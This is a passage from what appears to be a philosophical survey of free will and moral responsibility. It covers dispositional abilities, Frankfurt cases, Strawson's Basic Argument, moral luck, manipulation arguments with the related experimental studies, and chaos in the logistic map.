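A more recent group of compatibilists, including Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, start by observing that things keep many of their powers while not using them. A glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf. Fragility is a disposition, a property that shows itself in certain conditions. These compatibilists think abilities are dispositions too. Vetter and Jaster (2017) explain in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that, on this view, a person is able to do something if she is disposed to do it when she tries, or when something else suitably motivates her.

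This differs from the conditional analysis, though it sounds similar, because a thing can have a disposition even when the matching conditional is false. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it. The same is true of a glass that a sorcerer will harden the instant anything strikes it. It would not break if struck, but until the sorcerer acts, it is as fragile as any other glass. David Lewis proposed that a fragile thing has some internal structure such that, if something struck it and it kept that structure for long enough, the blow and the structure together would cause it to break. Vihvelin adapted this to abilities. Suppose a hypnotist will paralyse Ruth's hand if she tries to close the till. It is then false that she would close the till if she tried. But she still has the ability to close it, because her hand works normally for now and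 she would succeed if it went on working.

Danielle is presumably disposed to pick up a blond puppy when she tries, so a theory of bodily ability alone would again give the wrong answer. Vihvelin therefore treats free will as a bundle of dispositions that includes dispositions to form beliefs, weigh reasons and choose. Smith assesses a person's capacity to choose well by what she would do across a range of similar situations. Ruth might have closed the till if she had noticed a camera, or remembered that her employer was close to bankruptcy. Danielle would have avoided the blond puppy in all such variations. This difference between them is real whether or not the laws are deterministic.

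Vetter and Jaster argue that the theory still inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. It is also unclear which kind of ability matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* compares two trained tennis players, one standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, the other miles from any court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving. An incompatibilist can agree that determinism doesn't take away Ruth's general ability to close tills, but she may still have lacked the specific ability.

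Vihvelin answers this by distinguishing a narrow ability, which consists of the required skill and the physical and psychological capacity to use it, from a wide ability, which also requires suitable surroundings. Ruth had both, since her hands worked, the till was in front of her and nobody was in the way. The two sides dispute whether the remote past counts as an obstacle, as a locked drawer would. If Ruth had used her ability, either the past or the laws would have been different, so dispositionalists still need something like Lewis's reply to the Consequence Argument. They make that reply less strange by showing that the ability is an ordinary property of Ruth, which she has whether or not she uses it.

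### Options at the level of agents

Christian List agrees with libertarians that Ruth must really have had more than one option, but thinks that she could have had several even if physics is deterministic. Psychology describes people more coarsely than physics does, so many arrangements of particles would all count as "Ruth is at the till, wondering whether she would get caught". Suppose that the laws of physics lead from some of these arrangements to her taking the money, and from others to her closing the till. Each arrangement has only one future, but everything we could say about her thoughts and actions up to that point is compatible with either outcome. List concludes that both outcomes were possible at the level of agents.

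He thinks the Consequence Argument makes a category mistake because van Inwagen moves from claims about particles to claims about agents, which mixes two kinds of possibility. An argument only about particles would have no implications for actions, and one only about agents would need the premise that people's past thoughts and actions, together with the laws of psychology, determine what they do next, which he thinks is false.

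In *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, Birch (2020) disputes this. List defines an agent's options as all the continuations of her past as described at the level of agents. Birch first objects that this definition assumes compatibilism instead of supporting it, because an incompatibilist would say that the physical past limits her options too. Birch leaves the notion of an agent's options undefined and connects it to physics with a bridging principle, which says that a complete course of events is open to an agent only if it is open at both the agent level and the physical level. This requires, among other things, that it share the actual physical past. He then lets "Np" mean that no course of events open to the agent makes p false. Beta, the rule that failed in van Inwagen's original proof, is valid for this N, because if p and "if p, then q" are true in every open course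 of events, so is q.

Let M be the truth about which physical histories give rise to which histories of thoughts and actions. With P₀, L and R as before, the argument for Ruth is:

1. □((P₀ & L & M) → R), from determinism and the dependence of actions on physics.
2. □(P₀ → (L → (M → R))), which rearranges line 1.
3. N(P₀ → (L → (M → R))), from line 2 by alpha.
4. NP₀, the fixed past.
5. N(L → (M → R)), from lines 3 and 4 by beta.
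6. NL, the fixed laws.
7. N(M → R), from lines 5 and 6 by beta.
8. NM, the fixed relation between the levels.
9. NR, from lines 7 and 8 by beta.

So Ruth had no option but to take the money, which is a conclusion about an action rather than about particles. List could reject the bridging principle. Birch expects him to say that it changes the meaning of "can", a word that belongs to our talk about agents. Birch replies that people apply "can" across levels all the time. For example, someone may truly say that she can try to stop a virus spreading but cannot stop it mutating, although a mutation is a physical event.

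Birch shows that the argument needn't rest on a category mistake. He doesn't show that List is wrong, since he allows that List can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the bridging principle. But in a deterministic world, the arrangements of particles that lead to Ruth's closing the till have different histories from the actual one at every earlier moment, including those before there were people. If List rejects the principle, he therefore has to say that Ruth was able to do something she would have done only if the remote past had been different in microscopic detail. Some of the compatibilists who answered the original argument already say this, and anyone who found their answer incredible will probably find List's incredible too.

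### What people make of a conditional ability

Van Inwagen and many of his opponents claim to use "could have" as ordinary speakers do. In 2004 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked people to recall a difficult decision and say what they meant by thinking "I could have chosen otherwise". Sixty-two per cent described a conditional ability, meaning that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their thoughts or desires. Thirty-five per cent described an unconditional ability, meaning that they could have done so even if everything at the moment of choice had been the same. But these people were thinking about their own lives, and most people believe that their own world is not deterministic.

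Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves, in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, therefore asked Americans recruited online about imaginary worlds. In one world, Jim could always have acted differently even if everything leading up to his decision had been the same. In the other, he could have acted differently only if something leading up to it had been different. Participants read one version, about either Jim or themselves, and rated free will and moral responsibility from 1 to 7. After the researchers had removed those who failed comprehension checks, the three studies had 257, 265 and 246 participants. In the indeterministic world, average ratings were above 6 for both free will and responsibility in every study. The deterministic results were much lower:

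| Action in the deterministic world | Average free will | Average responsibility | Denied responsibility | Affirmed responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking a dog | 3.04 | 3.72 | 44% | 37% |
| Walking a dog, with the brain described as a mechanism | 3.02 | 3.75 | 45% | 38% |
| Murdering a stranger, with the brain described as a mechanism | 3.10 | 4.10 | 39% | 46% |

Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that most people are natural incompatibilists. Their results support this for free will, which about 65 per cent of participants denied in each deterministic version, but not for responsibility. No version had a majority who denied responsibility, and in the murder version more people affirmed it than denied it. Participants also judged Jim more harshly than themselves for the same murder, with average responsibility ratings of 4.60 for Jim and 3.58 for themselves.

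The wording of the deterministic text is also a problem. It compared the universe to a train moving down the tracks and said that only one choice was "genuinely open" to Jim. The researchers defend these phrases as accurate descriptions of determinism, but a compatibilist who believes that Jim is able to do otherwise would call the second one false, or at least ambiguous. So the studies are better evidence about people who accept that Jim has only one real option than about whether a conditional ability amounts to a real option. Read this way, the results are awkward for both sides, because quite a few people who had just read that only one choice was open to a murderer still held him responsible.

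### The device that never intervenes

Ayer and Chisholm both took for granted that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt named this assumption the principle of alternative possibilities and argued that it was false.

John Locke had earlier imagined a man who wakes in a locked room, finds a friend there and gladly stays to talk. The man could not have left, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door, so he still had alternatives of a kind. Frankfurt wanted a case in which even the decision is unavoidable.

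Suppose, then, that Ruth takes the money exactly as before, and that she meets every condition for responsibility you care to name. If you think that her choice has to be undetermined, imagine that it is. Now add a neurosurgeon called Black, who wants the money stolen and has secretly put a device in Ruth's brain. It monitors her deliberation. If she were about to decide to leave the money, it would make her decide to take it. As it happens, she decides to take it for her own reasons, and the device does nothing. The argument is short:

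1. Without the device, Ruth would deserve blame.
2. The device never acts, so its presence makes no difference to how she comes to take the money.
3. So she deserves just as much blame with the device in place.
4. With the device in place, she could not have decided or acted otherwise.
5. So a person can deserve blame for something although she could not have done otherwise.

Frankfurt argued that the principle had seemed true because we mistake our reason for excusing people who are coerced. When someone holds a knife to Ruth's child, the threat leaves her without an acceptable alternative and also makes her act. In his view, we excuse her because the threat makes her act, but we wrongly think it is because she has no acceptable alternative. He proposed that a person is not responsible if she acted *only because* she could not have done otherwise. This excuses Ruth when there is a knife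 but not when there is only an idle device.

If Frankfurt is right, claim 2 is false on the demanding reading of "up to", and compatibilists can stop arguing about what Ruth could have done. Many did, and turned instead to how the act actually came about, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on arguments for incompatibilism calls the "actual sequence". Fischer and Ravizza's theory is the best known of this kind.

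Vihvelin, who thinks that compatibilists should defend the ability to do otherwise, rejects line 4 because Black never uses his power to take away Ruth's ability to decide otherwise. Like the glass that the sorcerer is watching, Ruth is constantly at risk of losing her ability but still has it. This is a good point about narrow abilities, but Frankfurt's defenders can answer that the principle was supposed to require more than a narrow ability. Given Black's preparations, there was no course of events in which Ruth closed the till, and it is hard to see how her ability was of any use to her if it would have vanished the moment she began to exercise it.

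### The flicker and the warning sign

Most incompatibilists also attacked line 4, for another reason. The device has to respond to something. Imagine that Ruth always blushes shortly before she makes an honest decision, and the device waits for a blush. Then something else could have happened, because she could have blushed. She could also have taken the money because the device made her, rather than on her own. John Martin Fischer called these remaining alternatives "flickers of freedom".

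He also argued that these alternatives are too feeble to matter. Ruth doesn't blush on purpose, and if she had blushed, the device would have made her steal anyway. People who accept the principle usually think Ruth is to blame because she could have done the decent thing, and it would be odd to blame her because she could have blushed. An alternative must be what Fischer calls "robust" if it is to help explain her responsibility.

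Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet raised a more damaging objection by asking how reliable the sign is. If the absence of a blush guarantees that Ruth will decide to take the money, then something that happened before her decision determined it. Incompatibilists deny that she is responsible under those conditions, so a defender of Frankfurt who claims that she obviously is has assumed what the example was meant to support. If the sign guarantees nothing, and people who don't blush take the money, say, 99 times out of 100, then Ruth could have failed to blush and still decided to leave the money. The device would not have been triggered before she decided. If it responded only afterwards, she would already have made an honest decision, which is a robust alternative.

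Fischer accepts the first possibility, that the earlier sign determines Ruth's decision, but argues for a weaker conclusion. Without assuming that she is responsible, he compares her situation with and without Black's device. The device ensures that she has no alternative, but adding it gives no reason to withdraw blame. So if she isn't responsible, the reason must be something other than her lack of alternatives, such as how her decision came about. This avoids begging the question, but an incompatibilist who already thinks that the absence of alternatives excuses her will say that she lacked them even without the device.

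### Cases without a reliable sign

Alfred Mele and David Robb tried in 1998 to do without a sign. In their case, applied to Ruth, Black starts a process in her brain some time before nine o'clock, without her knowledge. The process will deterministically cause her to decide at nine to take the money, unless she decides on her own, at exactly that moment, to take it. It doesn't monitor or influence her deliberation. Ruth's own deliberation is indeterministic, and at nine it results in a decision to take the money, which pre-empts Black's process. It was settled in advance that she would decide at nine to take the money, but not whether she would decide on her own.

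Mele and Robb say that if Ruth's own deliberation had been heading for an honest decision at nine, Black's process would have prevented that decision from forming. A critic can ask whether something in Ruth could at least have begun to go the other way, which would be another flicker, or why a deliberation with only one possible result counts as free. Mele and Robb can reply that her deliberation did not have to produce its result, because Black's process might have produced it instead. No one has shown that the case is incoherent, but it is so contrived that a judgment about Ruth's blame may be less convincing than it was in the original story.

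Derk Pereboom's tax-evasion case also uses a sign, but gives it a different role. Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He is so selfish that he could refrain only for moral reasons, and only if he first became attentive enough to them. He can do so voluntarily at any time before he chooses, though he might still cheat afterwards. That level of attention is the sign that would trigger a hidden device to make him cheat. He never becomes that attentive, and he cheats on his own.

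This case avoids both halves of the dilemma. Nothing earlier determines Joe's choice, since he could have become more attentive right up to the moment he made it. Yet he could not have chosen honestly, because the device would have caught the necessary first step. He could still have thought harder about morality, but Pereboom argues that this alternative isn't robust, because it would not by itself have freed Joe from blame. A person can think hard about morality and then cheat, and Joe had no reason to believe otherwise.

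Defenders of the principle have two main replies. One is that Joe is to blame for cheating only because he is to blame for not paying attention, which he could have avoided. Similarly, a drunk driver who cannot brake in time may still deserve blame for the crash because she could have stayed sober. The other reply, from Ginet, is that Joe could have avoided choosing to cheat at the moment he did. If he had become attentive just before then, the device would have made him choose to cheat, but only later. So he may be responsible for cheating at that moment, but not for the fact that he cheated at some point, which was unavoidable.

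The first of these is the more persuasive. People do blame others for not thinking, and Joe seems to be a man who should have thought. But on this account his guilt comes entirely from his earlier failure to think, even though he knows while filling in the form that he is breaking the law, whereas the drunk driver does not choose to crash. Ginet's reply is consistent, but few people who blame a tax cheat blame him for the exact time at which he decided.

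According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Frankfurt's argument convinced most compatibilists but not most incompatibilists, and the debate continues more than fifty years later. In every published case, defenders of the principle can still find something the agent could have avoided, so no case forces them to give it up. But what they find has become less and less like what people ordinarily blame wrongdoers for. Frankfurt's side also has a plausible explanation of blame, on which a fact that played no part in bringing about an act cannot excuse it.

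That explanation does not by itself show that determinism is compatible with responsibility. Without Black's device, Ruth would still take the money for exactly the same reasons. But in a deterministic world, the remote past and the laws of nature led her to have those reasons and act on them, so we cannot remove the past and the laws from the story in the same way. Incompatibilists can therefore give up the principle of alternative possibilities and still object that an act with such origins does not really begin with Ruth.

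## Whether responsibility requires being the source of one's own character

Ruth took money from the till because she wanted it, thought she would get away with it, and cared more about having it than about her employer's loss. Someone with a different character would have left it there. If Ruth did not make her own character, it is hard to see how the theft could begin with her in the way responsibility seems to require. Philosophers call this condition sourcehood. Requiring it in its strongest form creates a problem for libertarians as well as compatibilists.

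### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can meet this condition. Applied to Ruth, his Basic Argument runs as follows:

1. When Ruth acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she wants and values.
2. So she is ultimately responsible for what she does only if she is ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
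3. She is ultimately responsible for how she is only if she consciously chose to be that way and brought it about.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some preferences or values to guide it.
5. So she is ultimately responsible for the result only if she is ultimately responsible for those earlier preferences.
6. By the same reasoning, she must have chosen the earlier preferences too, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
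7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices.
8. So Ruth is not ultimately responsible for anything, and neither is anyone else.

The argument does not depend on determinism. If chance events in Ruth's brain helped to form her character when she was a child, she had no more control over them than over her genes. Strawson agrees that people can change. Ruth could decide to become more honest, and she could succeed. But whether she tries, and how far she gets, will depend on what she is already like. He thinks that if she makes an enormous effort, she is lucky to be the kind of person who makes such efforts.

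Strawson reports that the argument convinces almost all the students he has discussed it with, and that only two had rejected it in fifteen years. Philosophers have been harder to convince, partly because of the word "ultimate". Strawson explains the word with the story of heaven and hell. On his account, people have ultimate responsibility if it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment or bliss could be a just response to what they did. One can easily think that Ruth deserves blame for taking two hundred pounds without thinking that eternal torment could be a just punishment for it.

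A milder definition avoids this difficulty. In an encyclopedia article in The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, Strawson says that ultimate responsibility exists if and only if punishment and reward can be fair without any practical justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a similar test from Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris. They imagine an all-knowing judge who deals with people after death, when punishment can no longer deter or improve anyone, and ask whether the judge could ever have reason to treat people even slightly differently because of what they had done. This test involves basic desert but not torment, and the eight steps apply to it equally well.

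### Whether the regress can stop

Strawson expects his opponents to reject step 2, and most of them do. John Martin Fischer objects that nobody can be responsible for every factor that contributes to an act. Ruth didn't create the money or the air she breathes, but that doesn't excuse her stealing. Defenders of the argument answer that they don't require responsibility for every factor. They find it incredible that Ruth could be responsible for the theft if *no* factor that led to it was up to her.

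Another reply is that responsibility comes in degrees. Perhaps Ruth would need to have created her whole character to be wholly responsible for the theft, but she has spent years strengthening some habits and neglecting others, so she could be partly responsible. Strawson has a version of step 2 that covers partial responsibility, which says that to have any responsibility for what she does, Ruth must first have some responsibility for how she is. She had none as a newborn, so if even the smallest amount requires some earlier amount, she can never acquire any.

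Daniel Dennett has compared this kind of reasoning to a proof that there are no mammals. If every mammal has a mammal for a mother, then any mammal must have an endless line of mammal ancestors. But there have been only finitely many mammals, so there can never have been any. The first premise is wrong, because mammals developed gradually from animals that were not mammals, although no generation differed much from the one before. Responsibility could likewise develop gradually as a child learns to understand what she is doing and to control it.

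The comparison with mammals shows that a premise like Strawson's can look obvious and still be false, but it doesn't show that his is false. We know that mammals exist, and biologists can explain how they arose, whereas the existence of ultimate responsibility is in dispute. A sceptic can agree that understanding and self-control grow by degrees and still ask why having more of them should make it fair for someone to suffer.

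Alfred Mele and Randolph Clarke reject step 2 more directly. Accounts of free action are often meant to explain how an act can be up to a person even though her character is not. If such an account succeeds, responsibility can begin with an act whose origins nobody was responsible for. A property can arise from things that lack it, just as living things are made of lifeless atoms. In everyday life, too, people ask whether Ruth knew what she was doing and could control herself, not whether she chose her preferences.

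Strawson considers a further reply, which he thinks has some support in how choosing feels. You are on your way to spend your last ten pounds on a cake when you pass someone collecting for Oxfam. What you do next seems completely up to you, whatever your character is like. So perhaps you have a self that is aware of your character's inclinations but decides independently of them. Strawson answers that this self must decide as it does because of the way it is, and you didn't create it either. A libertarian who believes that people cause their choices directly could deny that every choice needs an explanation of this sort, but would then have to explain how a choice without one differs from a random event.

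The regress follows from step 2, but the only reason to accept step 2 is the thought that it would be unfair to make Ruth suffer for the results of a character she did not choose. Many people are drawn to this thought when they hear about a murderer's appalling childhood, but far fewer are when they consider Ruth.

### Moral luck

In the 1970s Thomas Nagel arrived at a similar problem from the intuitive principle that people deserve blame only for what they control. Suppose a man is driving drunk and swerves onto the pavement. If the pavement is empty, he will probably get only a fine and a driving ban. If there are pedestrians in the way, he will kill them, and people will blame him for their deaths. But he had no control over whether anyone was there, so according to the principle he deserves the same blame in both cases.

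That much is easy to accept, but the same reasoning applies to more than results. A second man would have driven home just as drunk if a friend had not taken his keys, so the first man was unlucky in his circumstances. Both have a reckless temperament they did not choose. Finally, earlier events outside the first man's control led to his decision to drive. Once we subtract everything he did not control, little or nothing remains for us to judge. Nagel thought that we can neither give up the principle nor live with its consequences. He did not conclude that nobody deserves blame.

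One reply to the Basic Argument distinguishes control over an act from control over everything that made the act possible. A driver controls a car if it goes where she steers it, even though she didn't build the car or the road. In that sense the drunk man controlled his decision to drive, whatever gave him his temperament. This is a good account of what "control" ordinarily means, but it amounts to rejecting step 2 of the argument, so it will not persuade anyone who finds that step compelling.

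Some compatibilists think that people gradually become responsible for the character they started with by acting on it and revising it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy replies that the choices that shape a person's character are also a matter of luck. They either express the character the person already had, which was luck, or depend on accidents such as the person's mood and what happened to cross their mind. Levy concludes that these choices can't make people responsible for their character, because "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck."

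By Levy's definition, though, a trait that someone has by birth or upbringing counts as luck only if it varies enough among the people we compare her with. Being a genius is therefore luck, but being able to see that theft is wrong probably isn't, because almost every adult can do that. A compatibilist could base Ruth's responsibility on capacities that nearly everyone has, and Levy would then have to argue that luck still determines whether she uses them well on a given evening.

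In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation, and he counts this against Strawson's argument. Anyone who accepts Nagel's principle that people are responsible only for what they control is close to accepting that demand. But people who blame a drunk driver more when he kills someone are already blaming him for something that depended on luck.

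### Four ways to make a murderer

Compatibilists can insist that it doesn't matter where Ruth's character came from, provided that her mind works properly now. Derk Pereboom devised a series of cases to test this. In each of them, Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for selfish reasons, and he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. He has no irresistible desire to kill. He is often selfish, so the murder is in character, and he approves of the desire that moves him. He would have decided differently in some situations where his selfish reasons were different, and he usually does the right thing when those reasons are weaker. Only the origin of his decision changes:

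1. Neuroscientists can alter the states of Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that this will cause him to decide to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly. They intended this to lead to his present decision, and it does.
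3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way when he was too young to resist, and the training causes his decision.
4. Nobody manipulated Plum. He grew up in the ordinary way in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature cause him to reason selfishly and to decide to kill White.

Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then challenges them to find a relevant difference between any case and the next. If there is none, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom argues that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

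Mele's zygote argument uses a single case. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Knowing the complete state of the world and all its laws, she works out which arrangement of atoms in a woman called Mary will lead to it, and assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, that way. It grows into Ernie, a rational man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks carefully about what to do and brings about the event Diana wanted. If Ernie is not responsible because of how he came to exist, Mele asks, how does he differ from someone who developed from an ordinary zygote in the same deterministic world? Mele takes no side on whether compatibilism is true.

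Manipulation arguments therefore share a common form:

1. The manipulated person is not responsible for what he does.
2. There is no relevant difference between him and an ordinary person whose actions are determined.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for what they do.

A manipulation argument relies on a judgment about a particular person, rather than on the general rule for transferring lack of responsibility that the Direct Argument needed. But Björnsson points out in *Outsourcing the deep self* that its premises are in tension. More intrusive manipulation makes it more plausible that the victim is not responsible, but it also makes him less like an ordinary person. Diana never tampers with an existing mind, so Ernie is very like the rest of us, but it is also less obvious that he has an excuse.

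### Accepting the comparison or rejecting it

Michael McKenna accepts that the cases are alike but denies that Plum's manipulation excuses him. He starts with Case 4, the last in the series, and argues that readers who haven't taken sides should treat Plum's responsibility there as an open question, since compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about it. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, it should be an open question in Case 1 too. McKenna also points out that Plum still has much of an ordinary mind in Case 1. He doesn't take this to prove that Plum is responsible, only that incompatibilists aren't entitled to start from the firm verdict that he isn't.

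Pereboom can reply that a new example may help to answer an open question. In everyday life we rarely notice the causes of people's decisions, and the neuroscientists make them visible. The main weakness of McKenna's reply is that many people find it very hard to believe that a man deserves to suffer for a decision that someone else produced by pressing a button. Its advantage is that opponents can't defeat it by inventing a new kind of manipulation.

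Other compatibilists look for a relevant difference between the cases. The most obvious is that somebody intended Plum to commit the murder in Cases 1 and 2, but nobody did in Case 4. Pereboom answers that we could replace the neuroscientists with a machine that arose by accident and had the same effects on Plum. It would be strange if this change made him guilty.

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, quotes Harry Frankfurt's discussion of a devilish neurologist who manipulates someone's mind. Frankfurt thought the victim is not free if the neurologist keeps interfering, but saw no reason to deny that he may act freely and be responsible if the neurologist gives him a stable character and then leaves him alone. A compatibilist who follows Frankfurt can excuse Plum in Case 1, where the neuroscientists interfere just before the decision, and hold him responsible in the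 other three.

When compatibilists point to a difference between a manipulated person and an ordinary one, defenders of the argument can usually rewrite the case to remove it. To defeat the argument, a compatibilist would have to find something necessary for responsibility that an ordinary person in a deterministic world can have but no manipulated person could. This looks difficult because, whatever Ruth's mind is like, it seems that Diana could have designed a zygote that would grow into a person with a mind just like it.

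A compatibilist who can't find a relevant difference between Ruth and the manipulated murderer can either excuse Ruth because we would excuse the murderer, or blame the murderer because we blame Ruth. Which is reasonable depends partly on why we want to excuse the murderer. If it is because forces beyond his control determined what he did, the excuse extends to Ruth in a deterministic world, but not if it is because someone damaged his mind or used him as a tool.

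### What people respond to in manipulation cases

Chandra Sripada tried to find out which of these explanations is right. His 240 participants read about Bill, who thinks carefully, decides to kill Mrs White and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. In one version, a scientist called Dr Z had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly arranged his upbringing so that he would want her dead. In the other, a different family adopted Bill before Dr Z could begin, and he came to hate her by chance. When Dr Z had played no part, 91 per cent agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent when Dr Z had arranged his upbringing.

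Participants also rated whether Bill was misinformed or ignorant of morality, and whether the killing failed to reflect who he was "deep down". Statistically, these two kinds of perceived damage accounted for 82 per cent of manipulation's effect on judgments about free will and responsibility, and the remaining effect was not significantly different from zero. Sripada concluded that people excuse Bill because they think Dr Z has damaged his mind, a reason compatibilists can accept.

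Björnsson found a flaw in one of the statements about Bill's deep self, which included the words "Bill killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Someone might agree with this because Dr Z was the ultimate source of the killing, which is the incompatibilist's reason for excusing Bill. Björnsson removed such wording, added a statement that Bill deserves punishment, and repeated the study with 361 people, analysing the 301 who passed his checks. This time, 43 per cent of the effect of manipulation was independent of perceived damage. Models in which doubts about Bill's freedom led people to doubt that the killing reflected his deep self also fitted the data better than models in which the influence ran only the other way.

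Björnsson takes this as evidence that people have incompatibilist tendencies. It is evidence against Sripada's explanation, but the 43 per cent is whatever the questions about damage did not capture, which might include a reaction to Dr Z having *planned* the murder. Manipulation also did not excuse Bill completely. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that he was free, responsible and deserving of punishment was 5.1 when Dr Z had brought him up and 6.6 when Dr Z had not.

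In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw directly tested whether a manipulator's plan affects blame. They told 78 people about a government that destroyed its own country's food supplies, after which hungry workers raided a village, stole food and killed innocent people. The workers were equally hungry in both versions of the story and knew nothing of any plan. Participants blamed them less when the government had caused the shortage to bring about the attack (an average of 4.35) than when it had caused the shortage by accident (5.32).

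In a second study, with 334 people, the government always had the same plan. Participants blamed the workers slightly less if they attacked the village the government had in mind (3.89) than if they attacked a different one (4.27). Participants blamed the government about equally in both versions, so it seems unlikely that they were just shifting blame to it from the workers. Later studies suggested instead that they blamed the workers less because they were more inclined to think the government had *made* the workers do it when the attack went according to plan.

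Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases in 2013. According to Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, he found significantly different judgments of free will, responsibility and blame across all four. He also found that participants excused the agent significantly less for a brain tumour than for manipulation by another person. So Pereboom's accidental machine might well affect people's judgments, even if it shouldn't.

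Murray and Lombrozo tested the elements of manipulation separately in seven experiments, each with 480 participants and variations on six stories. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, which kills a man called Cedric. In the comparisons below, the businessman always means to kill Cedric. The ratings, from 1 to 7, combine judgments of his responsibility, freedom, blame and causal role, and are averages over all six stories.

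| What the manipulator does | Rating without this | Rating with this |
|---|---|---|
| Intends the other person's action, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Implants the desire to kill, for example with a drug, instead of changing the person's surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The manipulator's intentions made some difference, but implanting the desire made much more. People also held the tourist less responsible when the businessman meant to kill Cedric, although the businessman had no influence on what the tourist did. So part of the reason people seem to excuse someone who was manipulated may be a general tendency to hold a person less responsible when someone else in the story also meant harm. But the drug affected judgments of the businessman much more than anything about the businessman affected judgments of the tourist.

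Murray and Lombrozo conclude that the two premises of a manipulation argument can't both be true, at least if ordinary judgments decide the first. The average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only when the manipulator implanted the desire. But determinism doesn't mean that desires are implanted in people from outside their normal ways of thinking, so those cases differ from it in a relevant way. The conclusion is a little too strong. An average of 3.63 is close to the midpoint and suggests that people disagreed or were unsure, not that they excused the businessman. And the stories without a manipulator did not describe a deterministic world. In one, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and readers were free to assume that the businessman could have stayed in his seat.

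Still, the experiments make it doubtful that people excuse manipulated agents simply because something beyond the agents' control determined what they did. Phillips and Shaw's participants blamed hungry workers less when the government had planned the famine than when it was an accident, although the pressure on the workers was the same. Feltz's participants treated a tumour differently from a manipulator. An incompatibilist can reply that these distinctions are mistakes, and it does seem unfair to blame the workers more or less because of a plan they knew nothing about. But we could correct that mistake either by blaming them less when the famine was an accident or by blaming them more when the government planned it, and only the first would help the incompatibilist.

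## Whether chaos or chance makes room for responsibility

The Consequence Argument and the manipulation arguments excuse Ruth only if the past and the laws of nature settled what she would do. Some people think science has already shown that they didn't, because brains may be chaotic or because quantum physics has brought chance back into nature. Chaos could make the theft impossible to predict, but that alone doesn't help. Chance might help, but only if an undetermined theft can still be Ruth's doing, contrary to claim 5.

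### How chaos works

A chaotic system is a deterministic system in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that two copies of such a system start a distance d(0) apart. While they remain close together, the distance between them after a time t is roughly

d(t) = d(0)·exp(λt)

Here λ is a positive number, the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly neighbouring states separate.

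The logistic map is a simple example. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. If you start from 0.2, the next three values are 0.640, 0.922 and 0.289. If you start from 0.201, they are 0.642, 0.919 and 0.298, so someone who got the start slightly wrong would still make good forecasts at first. But after nine steps the first sequence is at 0.96 and the second is at 0.45.

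For this map λ is ln 2, or about 0.693 per step, so a small error doubles on average at each step. After nine steps an error of 0.001 should grow to about 0.001 × 2⁹ = 0.512, and the actual gap is 0.513. An error of one part in ten billion takes longer to grow, but 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, so after 33 steps the error is nearly as large as the whole range of x and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

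A change of variable explains the doubling. If x is written as sin²(πθ), then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πθ)cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ), so each step doubles θ. Only the digits of θ after the binary point matter, because sin²(πθ) repeats whenever θ increases by 1. Doubling a number in binary moves all its digits one place to the left, so a digit in the 34th place after the point, which makes almost no difference at the start, is in first place 33 steps later.

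None of this is random. Anyone who starts from exactly 0.2 and makes no rounding errors will get the same sequence. According to *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré was among the first to see that deterministic laws can make long-term prediction practically impossible.

Real systems can be far more sensitive than the logistic map. Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that if you left out the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe, you could not predict which way a billiard ball would be moving after about fifty collisions. But the electron is part of the complete state of the world, and in a deterministic world that state and the laws of nature still fix the path of every ball.

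The same is true of Ruth. If her brain is chaotic, that may explain why no scientist could have predicted the theft, but the argument from the five claims does not depend on anyone being able to predict it.

Chaos can't create chance, but it can amplify chance that already exists, so it could still matter indirectly. In these examples d(0) stood for somebody's ignorance. Suppose instead that some microscopic event really could go either way, so that nature itself leaves a tiny range of possibilities open. The same formula then describes how quickly this range spreads until it includes visibly different outcomes.

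### Whether there is any chance to amplify

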